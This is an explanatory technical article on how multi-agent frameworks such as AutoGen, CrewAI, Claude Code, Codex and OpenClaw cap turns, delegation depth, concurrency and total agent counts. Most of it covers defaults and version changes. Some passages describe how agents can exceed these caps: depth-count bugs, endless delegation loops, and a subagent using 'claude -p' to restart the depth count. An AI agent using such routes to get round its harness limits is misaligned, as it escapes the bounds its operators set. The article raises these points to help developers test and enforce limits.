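Microsoft's *Termination* gives an example with a poet, a critic and a limit of three messages. The user asks for a haiku about the weather in Paris, the poet writes one, and the critic objects to the number of syllables in the first line. The run ends before the poet can respond, because the user's request counts as one of the three messages. When the program runs the team again without a new request, the conversation continues and the count starts over. The poet revises the haiku, the critic approves it, and the poet uses the third message to say thanks.

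A message limit is also a poor guide to token use, because the input to each model call grows with the conversation. The poet's first call had 30 input tokens. In a third run with the same two agents, the critic's call had 746 by the seventh reply.

### The stopping rules

AutoGen has 11 built-in stopping rules, which it calls termination conditions. These five cover most needs:

- `MaxMessageTermination` stops the run after a given number of messages.
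- `TextMentionTermination` stops it when a message contains a given text, such as "APPROVE".
- `TokenUsageTermination` stops it after a given number of tokens. According to Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.conditions*, the developer can limit input tokens, output tokens or their total, and must specify at least one of these. The rule works only if the agents report their token use.
- `TimeoutTermination` stops it after a given number of seconds.
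- `ExternalTermination` lets code outside the team stop it, for instance when the user presses a Stop button.

The other built-in rules respond to events such as a reply from a certain agent, a call to a certain function or a handoff to the user. Developers can also write their own.

None of these rules applies unless the developer attaches it. Teams also accept a `max_turns` setting, but in version 0.7.5 it is unset by default for round-robin, selector and swarm teams. Microsoft warns that a run with neither a stopping rule nor a turn limit "can go on forever". In the poet and critic example, the two agents could keep exchanging messages until the account ran out of credit.

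A keyword is risky as the only stopping rule, because the run never ends if the critic never writes "APPROVE" and ends too early if it writes "I can't APPROVE this yet". In another of Microsoft's examples, the critic calls an `approve` function instead, which avoids accidental matches but still depends on the model to make the call.

Developers can combine rules with OR or AND. A team with the rule "ten messages or APPROVE" stops at whichever comes first. In Microsoft's example, the critic approved the poem in the third message. With AND, that approval wouldn't end the run until the tenth message, and without an approval the conversation would continue past ten. A message limit therefore caps the conversation only when OR connects it to the other rules.

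AutoGen checks its stopping rules only after an agent finishes a reply. A 60-second timeout therefore doesn't interrupt a reply that takes ten minutes, and a stop signal doesn't take effect until the reply is complete. To abort a reply already under way, the program has to use a separate cancellation token.

### Reply and round limits in the older version

AutoGen had more limits by default before version 0.4, which Microsoft released in January 2025. In version 0.2, an agent could send at most 100 consecutive automatic replies to the same sender, unless the developer changed `max_consecutive_auto_reply`. A group chat stopped after ten rounds, the default value of `max_round`. An agent also ended the chat if it received the message "TERMINATE".

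A developer who started a chat between two agents could also set `max_turns`. Each turn was a message and a reply, so three turns allowed six messages. In the newer teams, `max_turns` counts single replies, so three turns allow three replies.

Many tutorials still describe the older settings. A developer who moved a group chat from version 0.2 to a round-robin team lost the default limit of ten rounds and had to add a stopping rule to replace it.

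### Teams inside teams

A developer can place one AutoGen team inside another. Version 0.7 accepts a team directly as a participant. The developer can also wrap the inner team in a `SocietyOfMindAgent`, which runs the team and then writes a single reply based on its messages. AutoGen doesn't limit the number of nested layers. The developer defines these layers in code, so a standard team can't add more during a run unless its agents have a tool for that.

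Each team has its own stopping rules, which reset after every run. Suppose an outer team with a limit of ten turns alternates between a writer and a research team, which also has a limit of ten. The research team gets five of the outer turns and can use ten of its own each time, so the researchers can give up to 50 replies while the writer gives five, and neither team exceeds its limit.

Every nested team needs its own stopping rule, because the outer team checks its rules only after a participant has finished. If the research team has no stopping rule, it may never return control, and the outer team's message limit, token limit and timeout would then have no effect.

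### Magentic-One's turn and stall limits

Magentic-One, which Microsoft's researchers introduced in November 2024, is a ready-made AutoGen team led by an agent called the orchestrator. The orchestrator writes a plan and directs specialists, such as a web-browsing agent and a coding agent. Before each turn, its model fills in a progress ledger, which records whether the task is complete, whether the team is making progress and whether it is repeating itself. The orchestrator then picks the next agent and instructs it.

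Magentic-One has a default limit of 20 turns in version 0.7.5. When the team reaches it, the orchestrator writes a final answer from the conversation so far.

The default stall limit is three. A turn adds one to the stall count if the ledger records no progress or a loop, and a productive turn subtracts one. When the count reaches three, the orchestrator revises its plan, clears the conversation and resets the stall count to zero, but the turn count continues. A team that never made progress would replan about every three turns until it reached the turn limit.

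AutoGen's code enforces both the turn limit and the stall limit, but the stall count depends on the model's judgement. If the model mistakes repeated searches for progress, only the turn limit can stop the team, unless the developer has disabled it with `max_turns=None`.

### AutoGen's status and its successor

AutoGen no longer receives new features. Atlan's *What is AutoGen* dates the last feature release, version 0.7.5, to 30 September 2025, and the announcement of maintenance mode to 2 October. Microsoft said then that it would keep providing bug fixes and security patches, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. In a later version of the project's README, Microsoft describes AutoGen as "community managed going forward" and directs new users to Microsoft Agent Framework.

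Microsoft released version 1.0 of Agent Framework on 3 April 2026, according to Ayswarrya G's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026). Its version of Magentic-One has three limits, and comments in Microsoft's sample code explain what each one counts:

- `max_round_count` limits the rounds of collaboration.
- `max_stall_count` limits the rounds without progress.
- `max_reset_count` limits how many times the manager may reset the plan.

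The equivalents in the framework's .NET version are `WithMaxRounds`, `WithMaxStalls` and `WithMaxResets`. AutoGen has no reset limit, so a team can replan until it runs out of turns.

Microsoft's examples set these limits to 10, 3 and 2, but these are sample values, not defaults, so a developer should set all three explicitly. In a July post, Microsoft (2026) calls the limits "the guardrails you set" and says the manager agent makes every other decision between the goal and the answer.

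By default, an AutoGen assistant stops after one round of tool calls, while an Agent Framework agent keeps calling tools until it can answer. A developer who moves an agent to Agent Framework without changing its settings may therefore see more model calls per reply.

### Crews and delegation in CrewAI

A CrewAI program defines a crew, made up of agents and a list of tasks. Each agent's role, goal and backstory describe its job to the model. Real Python's *Coordinating Teams of AI Agents with CrewAI in Python* explains that in a sequential crew, the agents carry out the tasks in order and each output goes to the next agent. If a researcher, a writer and an editor have one task each and can't delegate, the run ends after three tasks.

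In a hierarchical crew, a manager agent assigns the work. The developer can supply the manager or name a model that CrewAI uses to create a default manager. A reply in the forum thread *Does hierarchical process even work* describes how delegation works. CrewAI gives the manager delegation tools and a list of the available workers. When the manager delegates, CrewAI creates a temporary task for the chosen worker and returns the result to the manager. The manager can then delegate more work, ask a question or write the final answer.

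CrewAI's *Collaboration* describes two delegation tools. An agent uses "Delegate work to coworker" to assign a task and "Ask question to coworker" to get information. Each call names the coworker and includes any background it needs. The tools resemble spawn tools, but they can only run agents that the developer has already put in the crew. Each of those agents may run many times.

Agents in a sequential crew get these tools only if the developer sets `allow_delegation` to `True`. The default is `False` in the documentation for version 1.15.11, and codehalwell's *Agent API reference*, a third-party guide, lists the same value from the code of version 1.14.3a2. Delegation was on by default in an earlier version, according to CrewAI's *Customizing Agents*. A crew that relied on the old default will stop delegating after an upgrade unless the developer turns the setting on.

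### Limits on iterations, requests and time

In CrewAI, an iteration is one round of an agent's loop, roughly what the OpenAI Agents SDK calls a turn. The table gives the defaults for the settings that limit an agent's work.

| Setting | What it limits | Default |
| :- | :- | :- |
| `max_iter` | Iterations on one task | 20 or 25, depending on the source |
| `max_rpm` | Model requests per minute | None |
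| `max_execution_time` | Seconds spent on one task | None |
| `max_retry_limit` | Retries after an error | 2 |

CrewAI's documentation gives two different defaults for `max_iter`. CrewAI's *Agents*, for version 1.15.11, gives 20, but another page gives 25. The older documentation also gives 25, as does the code of version 1.14.3a2, according to codehalwell. The default is therefore probably 25, unless CrewAI changed it between the two versions. Developers can also set the value themselves. CrewAI's example configuration file sets it to 20, so projects that copy the file have that limit whatever the default is.

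An agent that reaches `max_iter` has to give its best answer. The run can then continue as if the task had succeeded, so a crew may pass incomplete research to its writer agent without raising an error. The OpenAI Agents SDK raises an exception by default instead.

The request limit only slows an agent down. With `max_rpm` set to 10, the agent can still make 600 model calls in an hour. The time limit applies to the whole task, including time the agent spends waiting for tools.

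Developers can attach a guardrail, which checks the agent's output. In version 1.14.3a2, if the output fails the check, the agent tries again up to three times by default, which adds to the work.

The agent settings in that version do not cap the number of delegations. According to codehalwell's *Tools, @tool decorator, and MCP*, a tool's `max_usage_count` limits how often an agent may call it during one task. The default is no limit, and CrewAI attaches the delegation tools automatically, so developers rarely handle them directly. The settings also lack a budget for the whole crew, and `max_tokens` applies only to a single model call.

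Failed delegations can use up iterations without doing any work. In the forum thread *Hierarchical Process*, a user reports that the manager's tool listed only the manager itself as a possible coworker. Every attempt to reach the report writer failed, and the manager kept trying until it timed out. A log in *Infinite loop with context error* shows 36 failed delegation calls by a manager. This exceeds both published values of `max_iter`, so the count may cover more than one task or attempt.

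### Whether a coworker can delegate again

The evidence is mixed on whether an agent can pass on work it received from another agent. CrewAI treats this as possible, since its troubleshooting advice lists the problem "Agents delegate back and forth indefinitely". The suggested fix is to let the manager delegate and set `allow_delegation=False` for the specialists, with the comment "No re-delegation".

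Early CrewAI code, by contrast, appears to stop delegation at depth 1. In a copy on Hugging Face, the delegation tool runs the coworker with a task and some context but doesn't pass it any tools. CrewAI adds delegation tools when the crew starts a task from its list, and this call appears to skip that step, so the coworker would have only its own tools. The first agent could still send the same coworker one request after another, which may look like a loop in the logs.

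That copy dates from 2024 or earlier, so current versions may work differently. A developer who needs to prevent further delegation should switch it off for every agent that only receives work.

### Two agents that delegate to each other

Suppose a sequential crew has a writer and a researcher, both with delegation on and a limit of 25 iterations. The writer's task is to produce an article. Under their instructions, the writer must send every factual question to the researcher, and the researcher must have the writer check the wording of every finding.

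If a coworker can't delegate again, the writer's `max_iter` limits the number of delegations. The writer can call the researcher once in each of its 25 iterations, and the researcher can use 25 iterations each time. This allows up to 650 model calls, 625 by the researcher and 25 by the writer, after which the writer has to give its best answer. If both limits are 20, the maximum is 420. Setting the researcher's `max_rpm` to 10 would spread its 625 calls over about an hour but wouldn't reduce their number.

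If a coworker can delegate again, two agents can keep delegating to each other forever. For example, a writer asks a researcher for a fact in its first iteration, and the researcher delegates the wording back to the writer. The writer then starts a new temporary task and asks the researcher again. Each temporary task has its own iteration count, so the loop never reaches `max_iter`. The turn limit in the OpenAI Agents SDK fails in the same way when an agent can call itself as a tool.

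In that case, `max_execution_time` is the only one of the three limits that can end the chain. The writer's original task stays open during the delegated work, so that time counts toward its limit. With a limit of 300 seconds, the task should time out after five minutes, however long the chain is. But no time limit is set by default, and without one the chain continues until one of the models does the work itself or the program fails, for instance by exceeding Python's limit on nested function calls.

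Turning delegation off for the researcher prevents the chain. The writer can still ask the researcher for facts, and if the wording needs a check, the developer can add one as a separate task at the end of the list.

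## Limits on how deeply subagents can nest

A depth cap can stop a chain in which each agent makes a single call to start the next one, which a turn limit can't do. Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw record how far each agent is from the lead agent, which lets them limit the tree to a set number of layers. In late 2026, the default was three layers in Claude Code and five in OpenClaw. Codex had a default of one in May 2026, but OpenAI's newer documentation doesn't list the setting.

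### How a framework counts layers

When an agent at depth d calls the spawn tool, the framework gives the new agent depth d + 1 and stores that number with it. If the cap is D, an agent at depth D can't start another. With a cap of three, the lead agent can start a code reviewer at depth 1, the reviewer can start a verifier at depth 2, and the verifier can start a test runner at depth 3, but the test runner can't start another agent.

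A framework can enforce the cap by leaving the spawn tool out of the list of tools it gives to an agent at the limit, so the model can't request another agent or waste a turn trying. Alternatively, it can keep the tool in the list and return an error when an agent at the limit calls it. The failed call uses part of a turn, and the model may try again unless the error message includes instructions for what to do instead.

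Reaching a depth limit doesn't normally end the run, whereas LangGraph raises an exception at its recursion limit. An agent at the depth limit still has its task and its other tools, so it can read the files or run the tests itself and return a report. Lowering the limit therefore changes which agent does the work and how much that agent has to fit into its context window, though the user may not notice any difference.

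### Claude Code's current rule

Anthropic recommends nested subagents for a delegated task that splits into parallel parts, such as a review in which the reviewer starts one verifier per finding. The reviewer runs at depth 1 and the verifiers at depth 2, which uses two of the three layers that Claude Code allowed by default in November 2026. Each verifier can start subagents at depth 3, for example to search the project's history for the change that introduced a bug. Subagents at depth 3 don't get the `Agent` tool, so they can't start others.

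The environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH` changes the limit. Its value is the number of layers below the main conversation, so 2 allows the reviewer and its verifiers but nothing below them, and 1 turns nesting off. Anthropic's description of the variable gives no maximum.

The variable applies to all subagents, but a developer can also stop one kind of subagent from spawning others by editing its definition file, either leaving `Agent` out of the list of tools or adding it to the list of forbidden ones. Anthropic suggests this for a reviewer that should only read, because the reviewer might otherwise start a general-purpose subagent that has editing tools and could change the code.

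Developers can't use a subagent's definition file to limit which kinds of subagent it may start. For an agent that runs as the main session, the entry `Agent(worker, researcher)` permits only those two kinds, but Claude Code ignores the names in the brackets when the entry is in a subagent's definition. Writing `Agent(test-runner)` in the reviewer's file therefore allows the reviewer to start any kind of subagent.

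Claude Code also withholds the `Workflow` tool from ordinary subagents at every depth, so they cannot use it to start scripted runs with many agents.

A nested subagent normally uses the same model as the agent that started it. If the main conversation runs on Opus and starts a reviewer on the cheaper Haiku, the reviewer's own subagents also run on Haiku, unless their definitions or the reviewer's request specify another model. A developer who wants a cheap coordinator to start subagents on a stronger model has to specify that model.

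In an interactive terminal session, each subagent waits for the ones it started, and only the top-level subagent's summary returns to the main conversation. If a program runs Claude Code without a terminal session and its user has turned off fork mode, the setting that lets Claude copy the conversation into a new agent, nested subagents run in the background and their parent doesn't wait. A subagent at depth 3 that outlasts its parent reports directly to the main conversation, so the lead agent may receive a detailed report on a task it never assigned.

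### Forks at the depth limit

A fork is a subagent that starts with a copy of its parent's whole conversation and the same instructions and tools. Forks are useful when explaining the background to a new agent would take too long. A fork at the depth limit still has the `Agent` tool, but calling it returns an error instead of starting a subagent.

This exception probably exists to reduce cost. Model providers can store the processed form of a long input and reuse it when a later request begins with the same text. A fork has the same instructions and tool definitions as its parent, so its first request can reuse the parent's stored input. Removing a tool would change how the text begins and lose that saving.

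Anthropic (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 in its changelog for 9 November 2026 at $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 per million when the model reads them from the cache. A first request with 150,000 tokens of conversation would cost $1.20 without the cache and $0.03 with it.

Forks also can't start other forks at any depth, though below the depth limit they can still start ordinary subagents. These rules became more important in August 2026, when version 2.1.232 turned fork mode on by default in interactive sessions, according to Anthropic (2026). Before then, Claude didn't start forks on its own unless the user had turned fork mode on.

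### How Claude Code's default changed in 2026

Claude Code subagents have been able to start other subagents since 10 June 2026, although the default settings prevented this for three days in July. Many descriptions of Claude Code are out of date and still state that they can't. The table shows how many layers each version allowed by default.

| Version | Release date in 2026 | Layers below the main conversation |
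| :- | :- | :- |
| Before 2.1.172 | Before 10 June | 1 |
| 2.1.172 | 10 June | 5, but a bug left some chains without a limit |
| 2.1.181 | 17 June | 5 |
| 2.1.217 | 21 July | 1 |
| 2.1.219 | 24 July | 3 |

JessYT points out in *Claude Code Subagents Can Now Spawn Their Own Subagents* that before June, the main session had to divide up all the work itself. A subagent that found its task too large couldn't pass parts of it on. Anthropic's release note for 10 June, *v2.1.172*, announced that subagents could spawn their own subagents "up to 5 levels deep".

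Nesting allowed a subagent to waste effort by passing its whole task to another subagent, which could do the same. The tree then grew deeper without dividing the work. With a depth cap of five, four agents could pass on a task before the fifth had to do it. On 7 July, Anthropic reported that subagents had become less likely to delegate their entire task again. This change in the model's behavior made such chains less likely, but the depth cap still limited their length.

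Version 2.1.217 then turned nesting off by default. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) classes this as a breaking change, meaning that existing setups might no longer work as before. The same release introduced the depth variable, so users could restore the extra layers. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026), the release also made Claude respond to a limit by doing the work directly or asking the user to raise the setting, instead of trying again.

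Three days later, version 2.1.219 raised the default to three. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.219 Major Updates* (2026) describes the new default as "up to depth 3 (previously 1)". Anthropic (2026) made Claude Opus 5 available in the same version, but the release notes don't connect the new model with the new limit.

Anthropic's changelog gives no reason for either July change to nesting. It does give one for the concurrency cap added on 21 July, which was meant to stop one message from starting an unlimited number of background agents. Anthropic may have switched nesting off while it dealt with the same problem, but that is a guess. The company's digest for that week mentions the concurrency cap but neither change to nesting.

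Suppose a team built a review process with four layers in June. On 20 July it ran as designed. After the update on 21 July, the subagents at depth 1 had to do the work of all the layers below them, and after 24 July the subagents at depth 3 had to do the work of the fourth layer. The process might still have produced its reports without any step failing, but they would have come from agents that had read more material and had no second agent to check their work. To restore the original process, the team would have to set the variable to 4.

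### Errors in counting depth

In its first two weeks, Claude Code's depth cap had several bugs that let subagents nest more than five layers deep. Anthropic fixed them in two releases in June.

The most serious one affected foreground subagents, which make the parent stop and wait for their result. Anthropic described the cap in its June digest as applying to background chains. Foreground chains had no working limit until version 2.1.181, a week after nesting arrived. The release notes reproduced in defaultperson's *Changelog* (2026) list a fix for "foreground subagents spawning unbounded nested chains". The fix applied the same limit to foreground subagents as to background ones.

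Such a chain could grow very long with little visible activity. At depth 100, one agent would be working while 99 others waited for it. Foreground subagents were also common then, because Anthropic didn't finish making background runs the default until 1 July. No other limit on the number of agents would have stopped the chain, because Claude Code didn't get its concurrency cap or its short-lived total cap until July.

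The other two bugs gave an agent the wrong depth. Anthropic released fixes for both on 23 June, described in NewReleases' copy of the release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.187*. Resumed subagents now return to their original depth, and forks now count toward the cap.

A resumed agent could exceed the limit if Claude Code recorded its depth as lower than it really was. For example, if Claude Code treated an agent that had finished at depth 5 as if the main session had just started it, the agent's recorded depth would be 1. It could then start four more layers, down to a real depth of 9. If an agent at the bottom finished and was resumed in the same way, it could add another four. The release note doesn't give the incorrect depth that Claude Code recorded.

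Forks caused a smaller error. If a fork added nothing to the count, a fork of the main conversation would have a recorded depth of 0, the same as the main conversation. It could start a subagent at a recorded depth of 1, and that subagent could fork itself. Repeating this pattern would allow ten real layers under a cap of five.

A subagent that can run shell commands may also be able to get past the cap by running `claude -p`, which starts a new Claude Code process. Anthropic's changelog for 3 November covers sessions that run this command but doesn't mention depth. The new process normally has its own session ID and transcript, and if it also restarts the depth count at 0, it could start three layers of its own. A developer who needs a firm limit should test this or block the command for subagents.

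### Nesting in agent teams

Claude Code can also run agent teams, in which several agents work in parallel and message each other. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes the feature as experimental, and it is off by default. The main session acts as the team lead and starts the others, called teammates. Each teammate is a full Claude Code session with its own context window, and the user can talk to it directly.

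Teams don't appear to nest. According to Anthropic, a subagent that Claude names when starting it becomes a teammate only if Claude starts it from the main conversation. Teammates can start ordinary subagents, though. Anthropic mentions subagents that "an agent-team teammate spawns" when describing which subagents run in the background.

It is less clear how the depth cap applies below a teammate. If Claude Code counts depth from the teammate's own session, each teammate can have three layers of subagents below it, which makes four layers below the team lead. With five teammates and five children for every agent above the bottom layer, there would be 780 agents below the lead. If Claude Code counts from the team lead, there would be 155, the same as in an ordinary three-layer tree.

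Teams can also pass work along without adding a layer. The members share a task list, and a teammate can add a task for another to pick up. For example, a teammate working on a login page might add a task to check the database. A second teammate might complete that task and then add another. Like handoffs in the OpenAI Agents SDK, this can continue for any number of rounds at the same depth.

A user who turns the feature on may get a team without asking for one. Claude sometimes names subagents so that it can message them later, and Claude Code starts them as teammates without asking for confirmation. In non-interactive runs, a named subagent is still an ordinary subagent.

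### Codex's depth setting

Codex originally had a fixed depth limit in its code. The change *Add configurable agent spawn depth (#12251)* replaced it with the setting `agents.max_depth`, which accepts whole numbers of 1 or more. In May 2026, OpenAI gave the default as 1, so the main session could start subagents, but they couldn't start their own.

OpenAI's sample prompt asks Codex to review a code change on six points, including security, bugs and test flakiness, with one agent for each. With the default setting, all six agents are at depth 1. If the security agent finds four suspicious functions, it has to examine them itself or report them so that the main session can start four more agents. A depth limit of 2 would let the security agent start those four agents directly.

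Codex handles the limit differently from Claude Code's usual approach. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Multi-Agent Orchestration v2*, explains that trying to exceed the limit returns an error with an instruction for the agent to solve the task itself. This gives the model an explanation and an alternative, but only after a failed call. If the security agent tried to start four subagents in one turn, it would receive four errors and then do the work itself.

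In an April 2026 guide, Vaughan calls the setting `agent_max_depth` and gives its default as 3. OpenAI's own documentation from May 2026 is the better source for the default that users had, although Vaughan may have been describing a newer version of the tools.

The setting may no longer exist. OpenAI listed it in June 2026, but a Chinese-language edition of the guide from September leaves it out. That edition lists five general settings for subagents, which switch the feature on or off, cap open threads, choose a default model and reasoning effort, and control a message about interruptions. The sample configuration for a code review has also changed. In May it set `max_threads` to 6 and `max_depth` to 1, but in September it set only a thread cap of 8.

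OpenAI may have removed the depth cap or only stopped documenting it. Removing it would match OpenAI's API, which caps the number of active subagents but sets no fixed limit on depth. A user who relies on the old default of one layer can check whether it still applies by asking Codex to have a subagent start another subagent.

Without a depth cap, the cap on open threads would still limit the depth of a chain, but only if parents keep their threads open while they wait for their children. If eight subagent threads may be open, for example, such a chain can reach depth 8, but no thread is left for a ninth subagent. If a parent instead closes its own thread after starting a child, that frees a thread and the chain can continue.

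### OpenClaw's orchestrators and leaves

OpenClaw sets the maximum nesting depth with `maxSpawnDepth`. In autumn 2026 this setting accepted values from 1 to 5 and defaulted to 5, so users could lower the limit but not raise it. In Claude Code, by contrast, users can raise or lower the default.

OpenClaw gives each agent a role based on its depth. An orchestrator can start other agents, while a leaf has to do its own work. With the default setting, the roles are as follows.

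| Depth | Role | Tools for managing other agents |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | Main agent | Can always start subagents |
| 1 to 4 | Orchestrator | `sessions_spawn`, `subagents`, `sessions_list`, `sessions_history` |
| 5 | Leaf | None |

An orchestrator uses `sessions_spawn` to start a child and the other three tools to check on its children. If the user sets `maxSpawnDepth` to 2, agents at depth 1 are orchestrators and agents at depth 2 are leaves. If the user sets it to 1, every subagent is a leaf. Leaves don't get the tools for starting or inspecting other agents, which shortens the list of tools the model has to read.

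Changing the limit also affects agents that already exist. OpenClaw records each agent's role when the agent starts, but it decides which tools the agent gets by comparing the agent's depth with the current limit. If the user lowers the limit from 5 to 2, an existing agent at depth 3 is still recorded as an orchestrator but loses the tools for starting more agents. It gets them back if the user raises the limit back to 5.

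This design depends on an accurate record of each agent's ancestors, which OpenClaw saves for every subagent. OpenClaw added the depth check in the same code change as nested subagents and the rules for their tools and reports. Claude Code also had a depth cap from the day it introduced nesting, but early bugs let some agents bypass the check when they were started or resumed in certain ways.

Reports in OpenClaw move up one layer at a time, so a fact that a leaf finds at depth 5 reaches the main agent only if four more summaries include it. Claude Code sometimes lets a deep subagent report directly to the main conversation, but OpenClaw doesn't.

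If the user cancels an orchestrator, OpenClaw also cancels all the agents below it, and `/stop` in the main chat stops the tree that the chat started. In a five-layer tree, this saves the user from finding every descendant, most of which have never reported to the main agent.

### The trees these defaults allow

The three defaults produce trees of very different sizes, even if each agent above the bottom layer starts the same number of subagents. The last column of the table assumes that number is five.

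| Product and date | Default layers | At the limit | Subagents in the full tree |
| :- | -: | :- | -: |
| Codex, May 2026 | 1 | The spawn tool returns an error | 5 |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 3 | No spawn tool, or an error for forks | 155 |
| OpenClaw, autumn 2026 | 5 | No spawn tool | 3,905 |

OpenClaw's tree has about 25 times as many subagents as Claude Code's, which has 31 times as many as Codex's. They would not all run at once, because each product also caps concurrency. OpenClaw's default cap, for example, is eight across all agents.

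The number of layers also affects how a large task can be divided. Suppose a user wants to audit a program with 125 files, organized as five services with five modules each and five files per module. In Codex, with one layer of subagents, the main session could start five subagents that each read 25 files, or start one subagent per file, in batches. If each of those 125 subagents returned a 1,500-token summary, the main session would have to take in 187,500 tokens.

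With three layers, Claude Code can follow the structure of the program. The main session starts one subagent per service, each of these starts one per module, and each of those starts one per file. The main session receives only five reports, totaling 7,500 tokens. This takes 155 subagents instead of 125, because 30 of them coordinate others. The main session also receives only 4% as much text as the file reviewers wrote, because two layers of coordinators leave material out.

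OpenClaw can run the same audit with two layers left over. The agent for each file could start one subagent per function, and each of those could start others to check its findings. A task with only three natural divisions doesn't need these extra layers, but the default allows agents to create them. Setting `maxSpawnDepth` to 3 would prevent the file agents from starting subagents, so each would have to finish its own review.

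## Limits on how many agents run at once and in total

Claude Code's default depth cap allows a tree of 155 subagents if each agent starts five, but normally only 20 can run at once. In late 2026, ordinary Claude Code subagents had this concurrency cap but no total cap, while scripted workflows had both kinds of cap. Codex and OpenClaw also cap concurrency. Codex applies one limit to the whole session, while OpenClaw mainly limits each parent's children separately.

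### A pool of places

Under a concurrency cap, an agent takes one of a fixed number of slots when it starts and gives it back later. A total cap counts every agent started, and the count never goes down.

Some frameworks stop counting an agent toward the limit on concurrent agents when it finishes its task. Others count it until someone closes it, because it may still have to answer a follow-up question. Under a limit of six, six finished agents can then use up the whole limit while none of them is working.

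Frameworks also differ on what happens when an agent tries to start a subagent and the pool is full. Some return an error, and the parent can then do the work itself or try again later. Others queue the request until there is room, with no further action from the parent. Queuing suits a long list of similar items.

Making agents wait for a free place can cause deadlock when agents nest. Suppose a pool has eight places and eight coordinators take them all. Each coordinator then requests a worker and keeps its own place while it waits. No worker can start until a coordinator finishes, and no coordinator can finish without its worker's report, so all eight wait forever. A framework can prevent this by refusing requests when the pool is full, or by freeing a coordinator's place while it waits. It can also use an ordinary program as the coordinator, since a program doesn't need a place.

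### Claude Code's limit of 20 subagents

Claude Code runs at most 20 subagents at once by default. When 20 are already running, the `Agent` tool returns the error `Concurrent subagent limit reached`, with an instruction not to retry. The tool works again as soon as fewer than 20 are running. Users can change the limit with `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_CONCURRENT_SUBAGENTS`, which accepts any positive whole number.

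The cap applies to the whole session, so nested subagents count toward the same limit of 20. A subagent normally waits for the subagents it started to finish before it finishes itself, and it presumably keeps its slot while it waits. Suppose Claude starts 20 reviewers, each meant to start a verifier for every problem it finds. While all 20 are running, none can start a verifier, so they have to check their own findings or report them unchecked, even though the depth cap would allow two more layers.

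With five reviewers running, 15 places remain, enough for each reviewer to start three verifiers. Once those places are full, the verifiers can't start subagents of their own until another subagent finishes. A user who wants the deeper layers to run has to keep the top layer small or raise the cap.

According to Anthropic, two kinds of run take a place without checking whether one is free: forks that the user starts by typing `/subtask`, and finished subagents that Claude resumes by sending them a message.

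Resuming finished subagents can push the number running well past the cap. For example, Claude might start 20 subagents, let them finish, start 20 more, and then send a follow-up question to each of the first 20. The first 20 would resume, so 40 would be running, and Claude couldn't start a new subagent until 21 of them had finished. However, the built-in Explore and Plan agents run only once and can't be resumed, and a message from Claude doesn't restart a subagent that the user has just stopped.

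Workflow agents and the members of agent teams don't count toward the cap of 20 because they have their own limits. A session with 20 ordinary subagents and one workflow of 16 agents can have 36 agents running below the main conversation, plus any teammates. Claude Code doesn't enforce the cap in ultracode mode, in which Claude decides by itself when to use workflows.

### The cap of 200 per session

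In July 2026, Claude Code also began limiting each session to 200 subagents in total. Anthropic removed this cap after a few weeks because long-running sessions could not start new subagents. It announced the removal in the digest for 3–7 August, which covers versions 2.1.220 to 2.1.224.

Anthropic didn't explain in its removal notice why it had added the cap. Its digest for 20–24 July lists the new limit of 20 agents at once but not the total limit of 200. The total cap was probably another guard against runaway delegation, since Anthropic also restricted nesting and concurrency that month.

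A fixed total doesn't suit a session well, because sessions have no natural end. A developer might keep one open for a week and have ten subagents review every code change. Under the old rule, the developer couldn't have started any more subagents after 20 changes, even though no more than ten had ever run at once. A loop that kept all 20 places busy with five-minute tasks would have reached the same total in 50 minutes, so the count alone couldn't be used to tell the two cases apart.

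### How dynamic workflows count agents

A dynamic workflow is a JavaScript program that Claude writes for a particular task and Claude Code runs in the background. The script contains loops and stores intermediate results, while the agents read files, run commands and make changes. Because the script starts the agents, the main conversation doesn't have to receive every agent's report.

Scripts start a single agent with `agent()`, work through a list with `pipeline()`, and run a set of tasks at the same time with `parallel()`, which waits for all of them to finish. In an example from Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, one agent lists a web application's route files, and `pipeline()` then starts an agent to audit each file. If the first agent finds 80 files, the run uses 81 agents.

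Some runs are much larger. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how Jarred Sumner used workflows with hundreds of agents to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Each file had two reviewers, and the work produced about 750,000 lines of Rust in eleven days.

The table shows the limits on a workflow in October 2026 and Anthropic's reason for each.

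| What the limit covers | Default | Reason |
| :- | -: | :- |
| Agents at once | 16 | Limits the load on the user's computer |
| Items in one `parallel()` or `pipeline()` call | 4,096 | An error is better than silently dropping items |
| Agents in total per run | 1,000 | Stops runaway loops |

The first limit is lower on a machine with few processors, or in a container that can use only some of them. The models usually run on remote servers, but agents may run tests and other commands locally, and running 16 test suites at once can keep a computer busy. Version 2.1.269 and later let users set this limit from 1 to 256 with `CLAUDE_CODE_WORKFLOW_MAX_CONCURRENT_AGENTS`. Anthropic doesn't describe a way to change the other two limits.

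Unlike ordinary subagents, workflow agents wait when the pool is full. Suppose a workflow converts 500 files, with one agent per file, and each agent takes five minutes. With 16 places, the agents run in 32 batches and finish in about two hours and 40 minutes. With 256 places, they would run in two batches and finish in ten minutes, if the computer and the model provider could keep up. The script doesn't take a place, so it can't cause the deadlock that waiting coordinators can.

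With the default setting, a workflow can use hundreds of agents, but no more than 16 run at once. Anthropic's announcement mentions "tens to hundreds of parallel subagents", which is easy to misread as the number running at the same time.

Agents in a batch may also start a few seconds apart. If several have the same model, tools and instructions, Claude Code starts one and delays the rest until that agent begins to respond, for up to five seconds by default. The rest can then reuse the part of the input that the first agent cached.

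The total cap matters most for scripts that loop. One of Anthropic's sample prompts is for a workflow that looks for flaky tests (tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail) and stops when two rounds in a row find nothing new. Suppose each round uses ten agents, and one of them reports the same test under a new name every time. Every round would seem to find something new, so the script's own rule would never stop it, but the total cap would end the search after 100 rounds.

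Claude Code warns users long before that, marking a run as a `Large workflow` if it schedules more than 25 agents or is projected to use more than 1.5 million tokens. The run continues unless the user stops it.

If an agent stops producing output for long enough, Claude Code restarts it from the same prompt, up to five times. Anthropic doesn't specify whether a restart counts as another agent toward the limit of 1,000. If it doesn't, a run with 1,000 agents could include up to 6,000 attempts.

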